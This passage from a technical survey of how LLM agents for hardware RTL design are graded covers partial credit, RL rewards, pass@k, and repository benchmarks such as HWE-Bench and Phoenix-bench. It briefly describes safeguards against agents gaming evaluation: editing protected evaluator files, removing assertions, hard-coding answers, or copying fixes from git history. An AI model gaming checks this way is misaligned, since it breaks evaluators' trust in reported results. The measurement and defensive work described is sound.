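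The ladder gives the three failures different scores, but their ranking depends on the order of the stages. If synthesis came before simulation, the wrapping counter would get two points and the looping counter would get one. Evaluators order the stages differently, so ladder scores from two benchmarks may not be comparable.

The weighted sum ranks the wrapping counter above the bulky one, although only the bulky one works. When two designs both compile and synthesise, the wrong one wins if

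quality weight × (quality of the wrong design − quality of the correct one) > simulation weight.

In the example, the left side is 0.3 × (1.67 − 0.5) = 0.35, which is more than 0.3. Capping the quality term at 1 would lower the wrapping counter's score to 0.70 and put the bulky counter ahead. More generally, a wrong design can't outscore a correct one in such a pair if quality lies between 0 and 1 and simulation has a larger weight than quality.

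Even with the cap, averaging can rank an agent with no usable designs above an agent with several. An agent that submits the wrapping counter, which is unusable, for all ten tasks averages 0.70. An agent that submits six usable plain counters and four that don't compile averages 0.60.

### Partial credit for diagnosis

Knowing where a submission failed is useful even if the final grade is all-or-nothing. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on ten open-source designs, including encryption circuits and a small processor. To pass, a design must have the right ports, compile, elaborate, contain no unfinished parts, and match a reference in a formal equivalence check. Each model could use a short message about the earliest failure to revise a failed design, within a limit of three attempts.

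Five of the models specialise in RTL, and the other four are general-purpose. For each model and design, the table includes only the attempt that got furthest through the checks. It shows how many of these attempts failed first at each check.

| First failed check | RTL models (50 pairs) | General-purpose models (40 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | 27 | 0 |
| Compilation | 10 | 0 |
| Elaboration | 4 | 13 |
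| Completeness | 2 | 13 |
| Equivalence | 4 | 0 |
| None (passed) | 3 | 14 |

The breakdown shows how the models failed, which a pass rate alone would not. The general-purpose models did better. They never failed on ports or syntax, and every design they completed was equivalent to the reference. They failed because modules were missing, unfinished or didn't fit together. The RTL models mostly failed on the interface. The pattern is strong, but individual results may be luck because each pair had only one run of up to three attempts.

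Of the 90 pairs, 36 got past elaboration, so the design could enter synthesis, but only 17 passed every check. Susan and colleagues report synthesis eligibility separately and do not count it as correctness.

A grading stage helps with diagnosis only if designs regularly fail it. The project testbenches that Ghorab and colleagues examined accepted at least 95% of the code that compiled, so using them as a stage would give almost every design that compiled the same extra point.

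### Partial credit for training

Partial credit matters more in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose the model gives four answers: two wrapping counters, a looping one and an undeclared one. An all-or-nothing reward gives all four zero, so no answer is above average and the model learns nothing from them. The ladder gives them 1, 1, 2 and 0, so training favours the looping counter and discourages the undeclared one.

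*VERIRL* (2025) describes simulation feedback for Verilog as sparse and brittle because some generated programs have the right logic but fail over a small syntax error. Discarding these programs wastes useful training data.

Several projects use staged rewards for RTL models:

- Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, give nothing for code that fails to compile, some credit for a partly correct module name and port list, more for a full match, and the most for passing an equivalence check. Near-misses on the equivalence check score slightly below a pass.
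- Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, check syntax, function, synthesis and PPA in that order. After a failure, all later stages score zero.
- Zhou and colleagues use weights of 0.1 for syntax, 1 for function and 10 for PPA, and also stop at the first failure.

With Zhou and colleagues' weights, a correct design that matches the reference's PPA scores 11.1. The looping counter scores 1.1 and the wrapping counter scores 0.1. If the bulky counter differs from the reference only in area, it scores 6.1. A small but wrong circuit therefore can't outscore a correct one, as it could in the weighted sum.

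Credit for easy stages becomes less useful as a model improves. Chen and colleagues therefore set the weight of each syntax and synthesis reward to one minus the share of answers that earn it, smoothed over time. Once 95% of answers compile, the syntax reward has a weight of about 0.05, while the weight of the function reward stays fixed. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 87.2% of RTLLM problems within five attempts, up from 48.3%. The training also included worked examples, so the reward explains only part of the gain.

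The PPA part of the reward needs its own rule for combining power, performance and area. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards designs for contributing to the Pareto-optimal set and compares this with a single-number PPA reward.

More detailed credit can also make training worse. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of test cases it passed. Fewer groups of answers ended with identical scores, but the final model solved fewer problems than one trained with an all-or-nothing reward. They attribute this to the large number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one dataset, the untrained model already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five. An answer could therefore score above average by passing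 a few more easy tests, without doing better on the hard ones. Their solution gives less weight to easy tests and adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite.

The same problem can occur in hardware. The test from the section on testbenches checks the counter once at reset and once after each of 20 clock edges. The wrapping counter passes 16 of these 21 checks, or 76%, although it lacks the one feature that distinguishes the task from a basic counter.

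A reward designed for training can be a poor final grade. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), which trains a model to write Python, gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on passing tests. These partial scores make sense in training if many failures are crashes or empty outputs, but a user would have no reason to give 0.6 to a program that prints the wrong answer.

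### AIChipBench's acceptance rule

For the final verdict on a design, Wang and colleagues require every check in AIChipBench to pass. They write the rule as a product of five values, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

accepted = integrity × public suite × held-out suite × synthesis × local checks

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The agent has not changed protected files |
| Public suite | Outputs and stored values match the reference on the public tests |
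| Held-out suite | They also match with new model weights, inputs, resets and memory delays |
| Synthesis | The synthesis tool can turn the design into a circuit |
| Local checks | Small versions of the control logic obey five safety rules for 32 cycles |

One safety rule is that an accepted request may store its result at most once. The two smallest tasks omit the local checks. When an agent submits, the evaluator freezes the code and grades it on a separate clean copy. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent reaches its limit on time, tool calls or output before submitting.

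Wang and colleagues tested the rule on twelve designs with known defects, and some defects were visible to only one kind of check. The public suite rejected three designs, and the held-out suite rejected those three and seven more. Both suites accepted the other two. One worked in simulation but could not be synthesised, and only the synthesis check caught it. In the other, the protected evaluator had been edited, and only the integrity check caught that. In the larger test from the first section, the evaluator rejected 43 defective designs. The two suites together caught 29 of them, synthesis caught five more, and the integrity and local checks caught the other nine.

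Each extra required check also adds another chance of rejecting a correct design. If five checks each wrongly rejected 2% of correct designs, independently of one another, about 10% of correct designs (1 − 0.98⁵) would fail at least one check and be rejected. Wang and colleagues' evaluator accepted all 56 correct designs in the larger test.

The results also have to belong to the same version of the design. Otherwise, an agent could pass simulation, break the circuit while shrinking it, and still pass synthesis. *FPGA-GEN* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in its high-level synthesis workflow by accepting a design only if it passes the held-out tests, fits on the target FPGA, and has the same digital fingerprint in both sets of results.

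Under an all-or-nothing rule, the pass rate also depends on how missing results are counted. In one of Hu and colleagues' test runs, 298 of 350 designs passed, 9 failed and 43 had no verdict, mainly because of timeouts. The pass rate is 85.1% if the 43 count as failures and 97.1% if they are excluded. Hu and colleagues report a range of 85.1% to 97.4%, where the upper figure assumes that all 43 would have passed.

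### Several attempts at one task

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Wang and colleagues had four agents attempt each of 16 instances of AIChipBench tasks three times. In 26 of the 64 combinations of agent and instance, the three results were not all the same.

The usual way to summarise repeated attempts is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes. If c of n attempts passed, the estimate is

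pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts and two pass. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, three contain only failures, so pass@2, the estimated chance that at least one of two attempts passes, is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A stricter measure estimates the chance that all k attempts pass as C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts made and c is the number that passed. Only one of the ten pairs contains two passes, so this gives 0.1.

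| k | At least one of k passes (pass@k) | All k pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The same five attempts can therefore give a score of 100%, 40% or 0%. These are estimates for one task, and a benchmark averages them over all its tasks.

The estimates are rough when n is small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that failing or passing every attempt at a task doesn't establish that the true probability of success is zero or one. The problem is greatest when k equals n, as when Shi and Gao calculate pass@5 from five answers, because each task then contributes exactly 0 or 1. If the true chance of success were 0.4 per attempt, at least one of five attempts would pass 92% of the time, but the task's estimated pass@5 would be either 0 or 1.

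The all-k measure can be just as uncertain. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents that retrieve information, gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts, for which its formula puts the chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%. But if the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Ten attempts are too few to reliably estimate the chance of such a long run.

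In this formula, n has to be the number of attempts, not the number of tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of a single program that passes four of its ten tests. That attempt failed, but putting n = 10 and c = 4 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6%.

Reporting several of these measures shows whether failures are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. Hu and colleagues generated five designs for each of 85 tasks, and 407 of the 425 designs (95.8%) passed the public testbench. At least one design passed for 83 tasks, and all five passed for 80. If every design had had the same independent 95.8% chance of passing, all five would have passed for only about 68 tasks. Instead, all 18 failures came from five tasks, so the agent was reliable on most of the benchmark. Hu and colleagues do not call their figures pass@k because the five designs shared a context and so were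 not independent.

Agents can be much less consistent on harder work. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, many scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

The choice between best and average results also affects quality scores. Fu and colleagues compared each model's best Hardware Quality Index in five attempts with its average over single attempts. The difference ranged from 3.7 to 22.1 points across the 32 models, and it changed the order of some of them:

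| Model | Best of five | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 78.0 | 74.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash is better if a user can generate five designs and identify the best one, but that requires a reliable evaluator, which the user may not have for a new circuit. Claude-4.6-Opus is better if the first answer goes straight into the next step of a design flow.

Some agents generate several candidates and choose one themselves, so the fair comparison is between their final choices. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) lets its system use only the specification, its own tests and local tools to select a design. The official testbench then grades that design, and the reported pass@1 is the average over three complete runs. This score therefore depends partly on how well the system recognises a good candidate. Pass@k counts a success if any of the k candidates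 is correct, even one the system would have rejected. Success after repairs is a third measure, in which later attempts use feedback from earlier ones and so are not independent.

### From tasks to an overall score

AIChipBench has twelve tasks that require a correct accelerator and four in which the agent has to speed up a correct one without making it much larger. Its overall score is

score = 100 × correctness rate × improvement rate.

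The correctness rate is the agent's acceptance rate on each task, averaged over the twelve tasks. The improvement rate is the same kind of average over the four optimisation tasks, using the thresholds from the previous section.

| Agent | Correctness, all attempts pooled | Correctness, averaged over tasks | Improvement | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 48.3% | 52.2% | 47.9% | 25.0 |
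| Sol 5.6 | 61.2% | 62.4% | 39.3% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 49.8% | 52.4% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 55.9% | 57.1% | 28.9% | 16.5 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest overall score despite having the lowest correctness rate by either method, because its lead in optimisation slightly outweighs Sol 5.6's lead in correctness. It built correct accelerators in 228 of 472 attempts and improved existing ones in 184 of 384. Its score is 100 × 0.522 × 0.479 = 25.0.

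The two correctness columns differ because the tasks have different numbers of attempts. Each agent made 64 attempts at each of four tasks and 24 or 32 at each of the other eight. Those four tasks account for 256 of the 472 pooled attempts, or 54%, but have only a third of the weight in the average. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 37% of attempts at those four tasks and 62% at the other eight, so pooling lowers its rate by nearly four points. Sol 5.6's results were more even, so its rate falls by only about one point.

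Using pooled rates would change the ranking. Sol 5.6 would overtake Fable 5.1, by 24.1 to 23.1, and Opus 5.5 would overtake Astra 6, by 16.2 to 15.9. Averaging over tasks is easier to justify, because the number of attempts at a task doesn't indicate its importance. But averaging also involves a choice, because it gives a four-layer test model the same weight as a complete accelerator.

Multiplying the two rates favours agents that do reasonably well at both. Rates of 50% and 50% give a score of 25, while 90% and 10% give 9, although both pairs average 50%. Wang and colleagues interpret the product as the chance that an agent succeeds at one random task of each kind, if the two results are independent. It isn't the chance that an agent builds an accelerator and then speeds up the same one, because the optimisation tasks start from a reference design.

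If the score were the average of the two rates instead, Sol 5.6 would lead Fable 5.1 by 50.8 to 50.1. With equal weight for all sixteen tasks, it would lead by 56.6 to 51.1. First place is also uncertain under the official formula. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the task instances, Fable 5.1 came first in 58% of the samples and Sol 5.6 in 42%. Both scored above the other two agents under every definition that included optimisation, so their place in the top two is much more certain than their order.

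### Counting the cost of failures

Acceptance rates ignore how long the attempts take. Wang and colleagues therefore also report

agent-hours per accepted design = total hours for all attempts ÷ number of accepted designs.

Time per accepted design is the total time spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of accepted designs. An agent that takes eight hours per attempt and succeeds in four of ten attempts averages 20 hours per accepted design. A faster agent that takes three hours per attempt and succeeds in three of ten averages 10 hours, despite its lower acceptance rate. The measure is undefined for an agent that never succeeds.

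| Agent | Hours per accepted design | Hours per improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Astra 6 | 29.3 | 39.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | 24.9 |

On average, Fable 5.1 takes more hours than any other agent to build a correct accelerator and the fewest to improve one, so the better choice depends on the job. The hours also vary widely between tasks. Building a full-size accelerator without a working design to adapt took between 46 and 184 hours per accepted design.

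Past agent-hours predict how long future retries will take only under assumptions about how repeated attempts behave. If an agent fails a particular task every time, more attempts add hours without producing a design. Counting agent-hours also gives equal weight to an hour of every model, although prices differ. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* instead estimates the inference cost per task, including the calls for writing tests, diagnosing faults and choosing between candidates.

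## How is an agent graded inside a whole hardware repository?

In most of the tasks described so far, an agent writes one module, and the evaluator knows its name, ports and expected behaviour. Much real work is changing an existing project, where a bug report may describe a symptom in one file when the fault is in another. To grade this work, an evaluator has to supply the project and test both the behaviour that should change and the behaviour that should stay the same.

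Each agentic problem in CVDP gives the agent a mini-repository instead of a full one, with a few source files, some documentation and sometimes a testbench. The grading tests are usually Python scripts that control the simulator through a library called CocoTB. They are hidden from the agent, so weakening the testbench doesn't help its design pass.

Pinckney and colleagues include only the files that a task needs in each mini-repository, so the agent doesn't have to search for the relevant code. Depending on the category, the prompt and files average 2,100 to 7,400 tokens, and the longest problem has 28,500. In the 26 problems closest to project work, the agent builds a new top module out of existing ones. According to Si2, an industry organisation whose benchmarking coalition is adopting CVDP, version 1.1.0 from June 2026 adds 100 larger problems from more than 40 open-source repositories,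 with bugs inserted by hand.

### Two kinds of test for a bug fix

Other benchmarks use complete projects and real bugs. On GitHub, developers submit bug fixes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. A benchmark can restore the project to its state just before the fix, give the agent a description of the bug, and test the result. SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in Python projects, made this method standard for evaluating software agents.

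Suppose a hardware project has a 4-bit counter that wraps round after 15, and two modules use it. A queue uses it to step through 16 storage slots, so it needs the counter to wrap. A lock uses it to count wrong passwords, and there the wrap is a bug, because the sixteenth wrong password sets the count back to 0. The developers fix the lock by giving the counter an option:

```verilog
module counter #(parameter STOP = 0) (
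    input            clk,
    input            reset,
    input            enable,
    output reg [3:0] count
);
    always @(posedge clk)
        if (reset)
            count <= 4'd0;
        else if (enable && (!STOP || count != 4'd15))
            count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

The lock sets `STOP` to 1 and the queue leaves it at 0. An agent might instead make the counter always stop at 15. This would repair the lock but break the queue, which would write every word after the sixteenth into the last slot.

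| Version of the project | Lock test (fail-to-pass) | Queue test (pass-to-pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Fails | Passes |
| Developers' fix | Passes | Passes |
| Agent's fix | Passes | Fails |

A fail-to-pass test fails on the original project and passes after the developers' fix, so it shows whether the bug is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes on both versions, so it shows whether existing behavior still works. An evaluator who ran only the lock test would accept the agent's fix. The queue test detects the damage only if it sends at least 17 words through the queue.

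A fail-to-pass test can also be too specific. If the lock test creates a counter directly and sets `STOP`, it will reject an agent that named the option `SATURATE` or wrote a separate counter for the lock. A test that enters wrong passwords and checks the lock's outputs would accept both.

### From 30,000 pull requests to 417 tasks

*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 30,000 pull requests from six open-source projects. Ibex, CVA6 and XiangShan are processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set, and Rocket Chip generates complete RISC-V systems. Caliptra and OpenTitan are roots of trust, which other parts of a device rely on for security. XiangShan and Rocket Chip are written in Chisel, a hardware language based on Scala that a tool converts to Verilog.

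The team kept merged pull requests that were linked to a reported issue. A size filter removed large reorganisations and new features. A language model then removed changes to documentation, build scripts and other material outside the design. A scoring stage favoured representative bugs that were easy to reproduce and needed little compute to simulate.

Many hardware bugs have no automated test, so a language-model agent wrote a test script for each remaining candidate, using the project's own simulation set-up where possible. The pipeline checked that each script failed on the buggy code, passed with the developers' fix, and did not depend on how the developers had written that fix. People then reviewed the surviving tasks for tests that passed for the wrong reason and environments that might not be reproducible.

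These checks show that a test can tell the buggy code from one correct fix, but not how many wrong fixes the test would catch.

The original bug reports were often too vague to work from, so another model wrote a self-contained problem statement for each task. Because these statements could give away the answer, a review step searched them for repair hints, file paths and simulation commands that were not in the original report. It also compared each statement with its test to make sure the test checks what the statement asks for and nothing the statement leaves out.

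The agent receives the statement and the full project, and has up to six hours and 500 iterations. The evaluator then runs the hidden test on the agent's final version. HWE-Bench counts a task as resolved if this test changes from fail to pass, and does not separately require pass-to-pass tests. The agent's repair of the lock could therefore count as a success.

At least one task seems to have wrongly passed the check for alternative fixes. Du, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* that the test for a bug in Ibex connects to three ports that don't exist in the buggy version. The port names appear only in the test and in the developers' fix, so an agent would have to guess them.

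### Results on HWE-Bench

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold resolved 70.7% of the 417 tasks, the best result among seven models. Forty-five tasks were not resolved by any model. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026) report in *OriGent* that by November, the leaderboard for version 1.1 of the benchmark listed seven newer systems with scores from 90.4% to 99.0%. The table shows the best result from April and the lowest and highest from the later leaderboard.

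| Project | Tasks | Lines of code | GPT-5.4 (April) | GLM-5.3 (v1.1) | Claude Opus 5.5 (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | 245 | 1,540,000 | 64.1% | 92.7% | 98.4% |
| XiangShan | 54 | 117,000 | 68.5% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Ibex | 35 | 551,000 | 91.4% | 77.1% | 100% |
| CVA6 | 35 | 403,000 | 97.1% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Rocket Chip | 32 | 47,000 | 62.5% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Caliptra | 16 | 364,000 | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
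| All | 417 | | 70.7% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 failed only four tasks, all in OpenTitan, so HWE-Bench can no longer separate the strongest agents. The record score rose 28 points between April and November, but some of that rise may come from changes to the benchmark, since the new version seems to have revised the problem statements of 50 tasks. Even if the revisions had turned all 50 from failures into successes, they would explain only 12 of the 28 points.

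In the April results, code size was a poor guide to how hard a project was for earlier models. GPT-5.4 did worst on Rocket Chip, the smallest project. Over 40% of Rocket Chip's bugs concern configuration or the connections between modules, compared with 20% to 25% in the other projects. These bugs are hard to locate because the symptom often appears in a different module from the fault. For example, on an Ibex bug in the reporting of illegal instructions, agents kept editing the controller, where the symptom appeared in the logs, although the fault was in the instruction fetch stage.

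An agent can also fix the right logic and still fail. OpenTitan describes its registers in separate configuration files and generates some of its code from them. On one bug, several agents corrected the RTL but did not update the register description or the generated copies, and the test still failed. A benchmark in which the agent writes only a single module can't test for this kind of mistake.

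Cui and colleagues also measured what share of the files each agent changed had also been changed by the developers. GPT-5.4 resolved the most tasks but had the lowest share, 62%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 93%. The other files GPT-5.4 changed were mostly related templates, test code and configuration, so a low share does not necessarily mean a bad fix.

Similarity to the developers' code is an even worse guide to correctness. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo compared the developers' fixes with 7,758 others that passed their tests. On average, the passing fixes touched 73% of the same source files, but the median fix reused only 12% of the lines the developers had added. An evaluator that compared the text of the two fixes would reject most of the passing ones.

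### Adding pass-to-pass tests

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, present Phoenix-bench, a benchmark of 511 tasks from 114 repositories. A fix must pass the fail-to-pass tests without breaking any testbench that passed before. In 320 of the tasks the design itself needs to change, and the others concern testbenches, build scripts and tools, synthesis problems or documentation. The developers' median fix changes 63 lines in three files, compared with seven lines in one file for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of SWE-bench tasks.

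The best result was 38.6%, for Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold. The older Opus 4.6 scored far higher on HWE-Bench in the same scaffold, at 68.1%. Stricter tests are one possible reason for the gap, and incomplete task descriptions are another. Phoenix-bench gives agents the original issue text, which for 37 tasks is just a short title. An independent judge found that 26.5% of a sample of 102 tasks lacked key details, so agents may have failed some tasks because they could not have known what the tests would check.

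One Phoenix-bench task shows how weak the "fail" half of a fail-to-pass test can be. The testbench uses a module called `oh_tristate` that the original project doesn't contain, so the simulator stops with a missing-module error. The developers' fix adds the module, and the testbench then checks it with four input values. The initial failure shows only that the module is missing. An empty module with the right name and ports would get past that error, and only the checks on those four values could then make it fail.

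Phoenix-bench's tests run almost every line that the developers changed, but the average testbench is only 50 lines long, so it may check few of the results. Zou and colleagues confirmed that the developers' fixes pass all 511 tasks and that an empty fix passes none. They also searched the 749 successful fixes from four commercial agents for signs of cheating, such as removed assertions or hard-coded answers, and found no confirmed case.

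Zou and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lies in finding the right files. When they gave Claude Code a list of the files the developers had changed, its score rose only from 38.6% to 39.9%. It solved 120 tasks that it had failed without the list, but failed 113 that it had solved. The researchers attribute the new failures to the agent editing files that needed no change. However, they report only one run with the list and one without, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions.

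Cui, Zhou and Zhuo use both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests in OriGent, which turns pull requests into training tasks for hardware agents. They built 18,257 tasks from 90 repositories. For 54% of the tasks, the original pull request changed no test files, so a language-model agent had to write new tests. The evaluator runs both kinds of test on the project before and after the developers' fix, each time in a fresh container. Before the fix, the fail-to-pass test has to fail because the design behaves wrongly, not because of a build error or a timeout. This rule would exclude the missing-module failure in Phoenix-bench.

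One task comes from LUNA, a library for building USB hardware. A circuit should send a stored message starting from a chosen position, but the first byte always came from position 0. The fail-to-pass test stores "HELLO, WORLD", starts at position 2 and requires the first byte to be L. The pass-to-pass test starts at position 0 while the receiver is not ready. It requires the circuit to hold H for three cycles, then move on to E once the receiver is ready. A fix that started in the right place but no longer waited for the receiver would pass the first test and fail the second.

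### Removing the answer from the project's history

These projects use Git, a program that records every version of the files. If a benchmark copies a project with its full history and then restores the version before the fix, the later versions may still be in the container. An agent could then pass the tests by finding the developers' fix in the history and copying it.

OriGent prevents this by deleting the history and starting a new repository containing only the version before the fix. The fix is also public on GitHub, so the agent that produced the example solutions for training ran without network access. Neither measure helps if the fix was in a model's original training data, which is possible for any benchmark built from public code.

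Cui, Zhou and Zhuo trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on tasks that excluded the six HWE-Bench projects, and its HWE-Bench score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%. The gain can't come from seeing those projects' fixes in the training tasks. It seems to come partly from working longer on each task. Before training, the model averaged 25 turns per task and often stopped after a first edit or a failed build. Afterwards it averaged 222 turns. A repository benchmark therefore also measures whether an agent can keep working with unfamiliar build tools, which matters less when the task is a single module.

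### Tests that need a commercial simulator

HWE-Bench runs OpenTitan's UVM-based tests in VCS, a simulator that requires a commercial licence. OpenTitan accounts for 245 of the benchmark's 417 tasks (59%), so a group without a licence can run only the other 172, which use the open-source simulator Verilator. CVDP's testbench and assertion problems have a similar restriction because they need Xcelium, another commercial simulator.

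A score on the 172 tasks does not substitute for a score on all 417. The table compares the two scores using each project's published results.

| Model | All 417 tasks | The 172 Verilator tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (April) | 70.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 68.1% | 74.4% |
| GLM 5.1 (April) | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (v1.1) | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| GLM-5.3 (v1.1) | 90.4% | 87.2% |

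In April, leaving out OpenTitan raised every model's score and widened GPT-5.4's lead over GLM 5.1 from about 8 points to 16. Leaving it out lowers the scores of most of the newer systems, because they do better on OpenTitan than on the other projects combined. No fixed correction can therefore convert a score that includes OpenTitan into one that leaves it out.

Even with a VCS licence, Du and colleagues could not get 29 of the OpenTitan tasks to run, so they report results on 388. Their method has the agent reproduce the bug, record how the signals change over time and trace the fault from that record. It raised the number of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved from 273 to 312. This comparison is fair because the model attempted the same tasks with and without the method. Comparing the result with the leaderboard is harder because the 312 successes are 80.4% of 388 tasks, but the score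 on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 74.8% to 81.8%, depending on the missing 29.

Phoenix-bench uses only open-source tools, mainly Verilator, so anyone can repeat its tests without a commercial licence. However, it leaves out projects whose tests depend on commercial simulators, as OpenTitan's do.

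## What does the agent see of the tool logs, and how much does it matter?

Compilers, simulators and synthesis tools write logs, and an agent plans its next edit from the part it sees, which we call the log excerpt. For the Ibex bug from the previous section, the logs showed the symptom at the controller, so agents kept editing the controller although the fault was in another module. The evaluator or the agent scaffold usually selects the excerpt, and the choice can change an agent's score even if the tests stay the same.

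### Why agents rarely get the whole log

A raw log can be too long for a model to read at once. *AutoChip* (Thakur, Blocklove and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first systems to return tool output to a model without human help. GPT-4 could then take in about 8,000 tokens, and a year later GPT-4o could take in 128,000. Longer limits help, but an agent that runs dozens of simulations still uses tokens on every line it reads.

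Much of that text is repetition, because one mistake can cause many messages. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 left out the word `reg` when it declared an output, as in the faulty counter header earlier, and the compiler reported the same error at lines 54 and 60. A missing `end` can be worse, because the parser misreads the code's structure and may report errors in valid lines further down.

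Simulator logs are even more repetitive. *Automatically Improving LLM-based Verilog Generation using EDA Tool Feedback* (Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) shows part of a run on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours. GPT-4o mini's first two answers each had 6,220 mismatches in 6,283 samples. A log with one line per mismatch would run to thousands of lines, although a single wrong expression could cause every mismatch.

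### Cutting the log of the wrapping counter

Suppose a testbench resets the wrapping counter and then checks it after each of 1,000 clock edges. The counter is wrong from edge 16 onwards, except when it passes through 15 at edges 31, 47 and so on. The testbench prints a line for each mismatch:

```
edge 16: count = 0, expected 15
edge 17: count = 1, expected 15
edge 18: count = 2, expected 15
[918 more lines]
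edge 998: count = 6, expected 15
edge 999: count = 7, expected 15
edge 1000: count = 8, expected 15
924 mismatches in 1000 checks
```

A scaffold that keeps only the last four lines drops the first mismatch from the log. The agent sees 6, 7 and 8 where the testbench expected 15, but not the values that led up to them. A correct counter reset by a stray signal at edge 992 would produce the same three values. The mismatch total helps a little, since a reset at edge 992 would cause nine mismatches rather than 924, but it doesn't show when the first mismatch occurred.

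An excerpt of similar length can show the fault directly:

```
first mismatch at edge 16, 924 mismatches in 1000 checks
edge   reset   count   expected
 14      0      14        14
 15      0      15        15
 16      0       0        15
 17      0       1        15
```

The agent can now see the counter go from 15 to 0 while `reset` is 0. Two of these rows are missing from the raw log because the testbench prints only mismatches. To build this table, the evaluator needs either a testbench that prints more or the waveform, a file in which the simulator records signal values over time.

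Keeping the start of the log would also preserve the first mismatch in this example. But if the compiler had printed 200 lines of warnings before it, the first 100 lines would contain no mismatch.

### What each kind of excerpt leaves out

The table compares common forms of log excerpt, using the wrapping counter as the example.

| Form | What the agent learns about the counter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
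| First compile error, with nearby source lines | Nothing, because the code compiles | Hides other, unrelated errors until the next run |
| Start or end of the log, up to a token limit | Depends on where the cut falls | May lose the first mismatch |
| Mismatch count | 924 of 1,000 checks failed | Gives no location |
| Signals around the first mismatch | `count` goes from 15 to 0 | May start too late to show the cause |
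| Formal counterexample | After a reset, 16 edges with `reset` at 0 expose a difference | Requires a reference or a formal property |
| Synthesis summary | The circuit's size and speed | Does not describe wrong behaviour |
| Full log in a file | Everything that the tools recorded | The agent has to know what to search for |

A formal counterexample is usually short, but its length depends on the state it starts from. For the wrapping counter, a counterexample that starts from reset needs 16 further clock edges, while one from an induction check may need only one. But an induction check can start from a state that the circuit never reaches, and an agent might then try to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

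The synthesis summary doesn't help with this bug, but an agent needs it when the task is to make a circuit smaller or faster. It gives the circuit's area and slowest path, which simulation can't provide.

A mismatch count can also mislead an agent. Blocklove and colleagues' version of AutoChip generates several candidates in each round, ranks them, and asks the model to improve the best one. A response without a Verilog module scores −2, code that doesn't compile scores −1, and code that compiles with warnings scores −0.5. Any other candidate's score is its share of correct samples. On the 1,000-edge test, the wrapping counter would score 0.076. A circuit that always outputs 15 would score 0.986, because it is wrong only at the first 14 edges. The next round would then try to repair a circuit that can't count, even though the wrapping counter needs only one more comparison.

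Counts can still guide a model towards an answer. One of Thakur and colleagues' tasks was to join six 5-bit inputs and two extra 1 bits, then split the result into four bytes. GPT-3.5's first answer failed 25 of 26 tests. Its next three answers started the first byte at bits 23, 27 and 28 of the joined inputs, when the right position was bit 29, and passed the tests up to numbers 2, 10 and 12 respectively. The model solved the task in the next round by joining the two 1 bits to the inputs before splitting. Showing the expected and actual bytes side by side might have saved some of these rounds, but this example doesn't show whether it would.

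### From compiler messages to waveforms

Thakur and colleagues gave models 120 problems from HDLBits and up to ten rounds of feedback. The model received the compiler's messages if its code didn't compile, or the simulator's if the code failed the testbench. In one version of the experiment, the model saw only the task, its latest answer and the messages about that answer. In the other, it saw the whole conversation so far. The table shows single-attempt success rates.

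| Model | Feedback kept | Without feedback | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Latest round | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude 2 | Whole conversation | 31.7% | 42.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Latest round | 26.5% | 37.5% |
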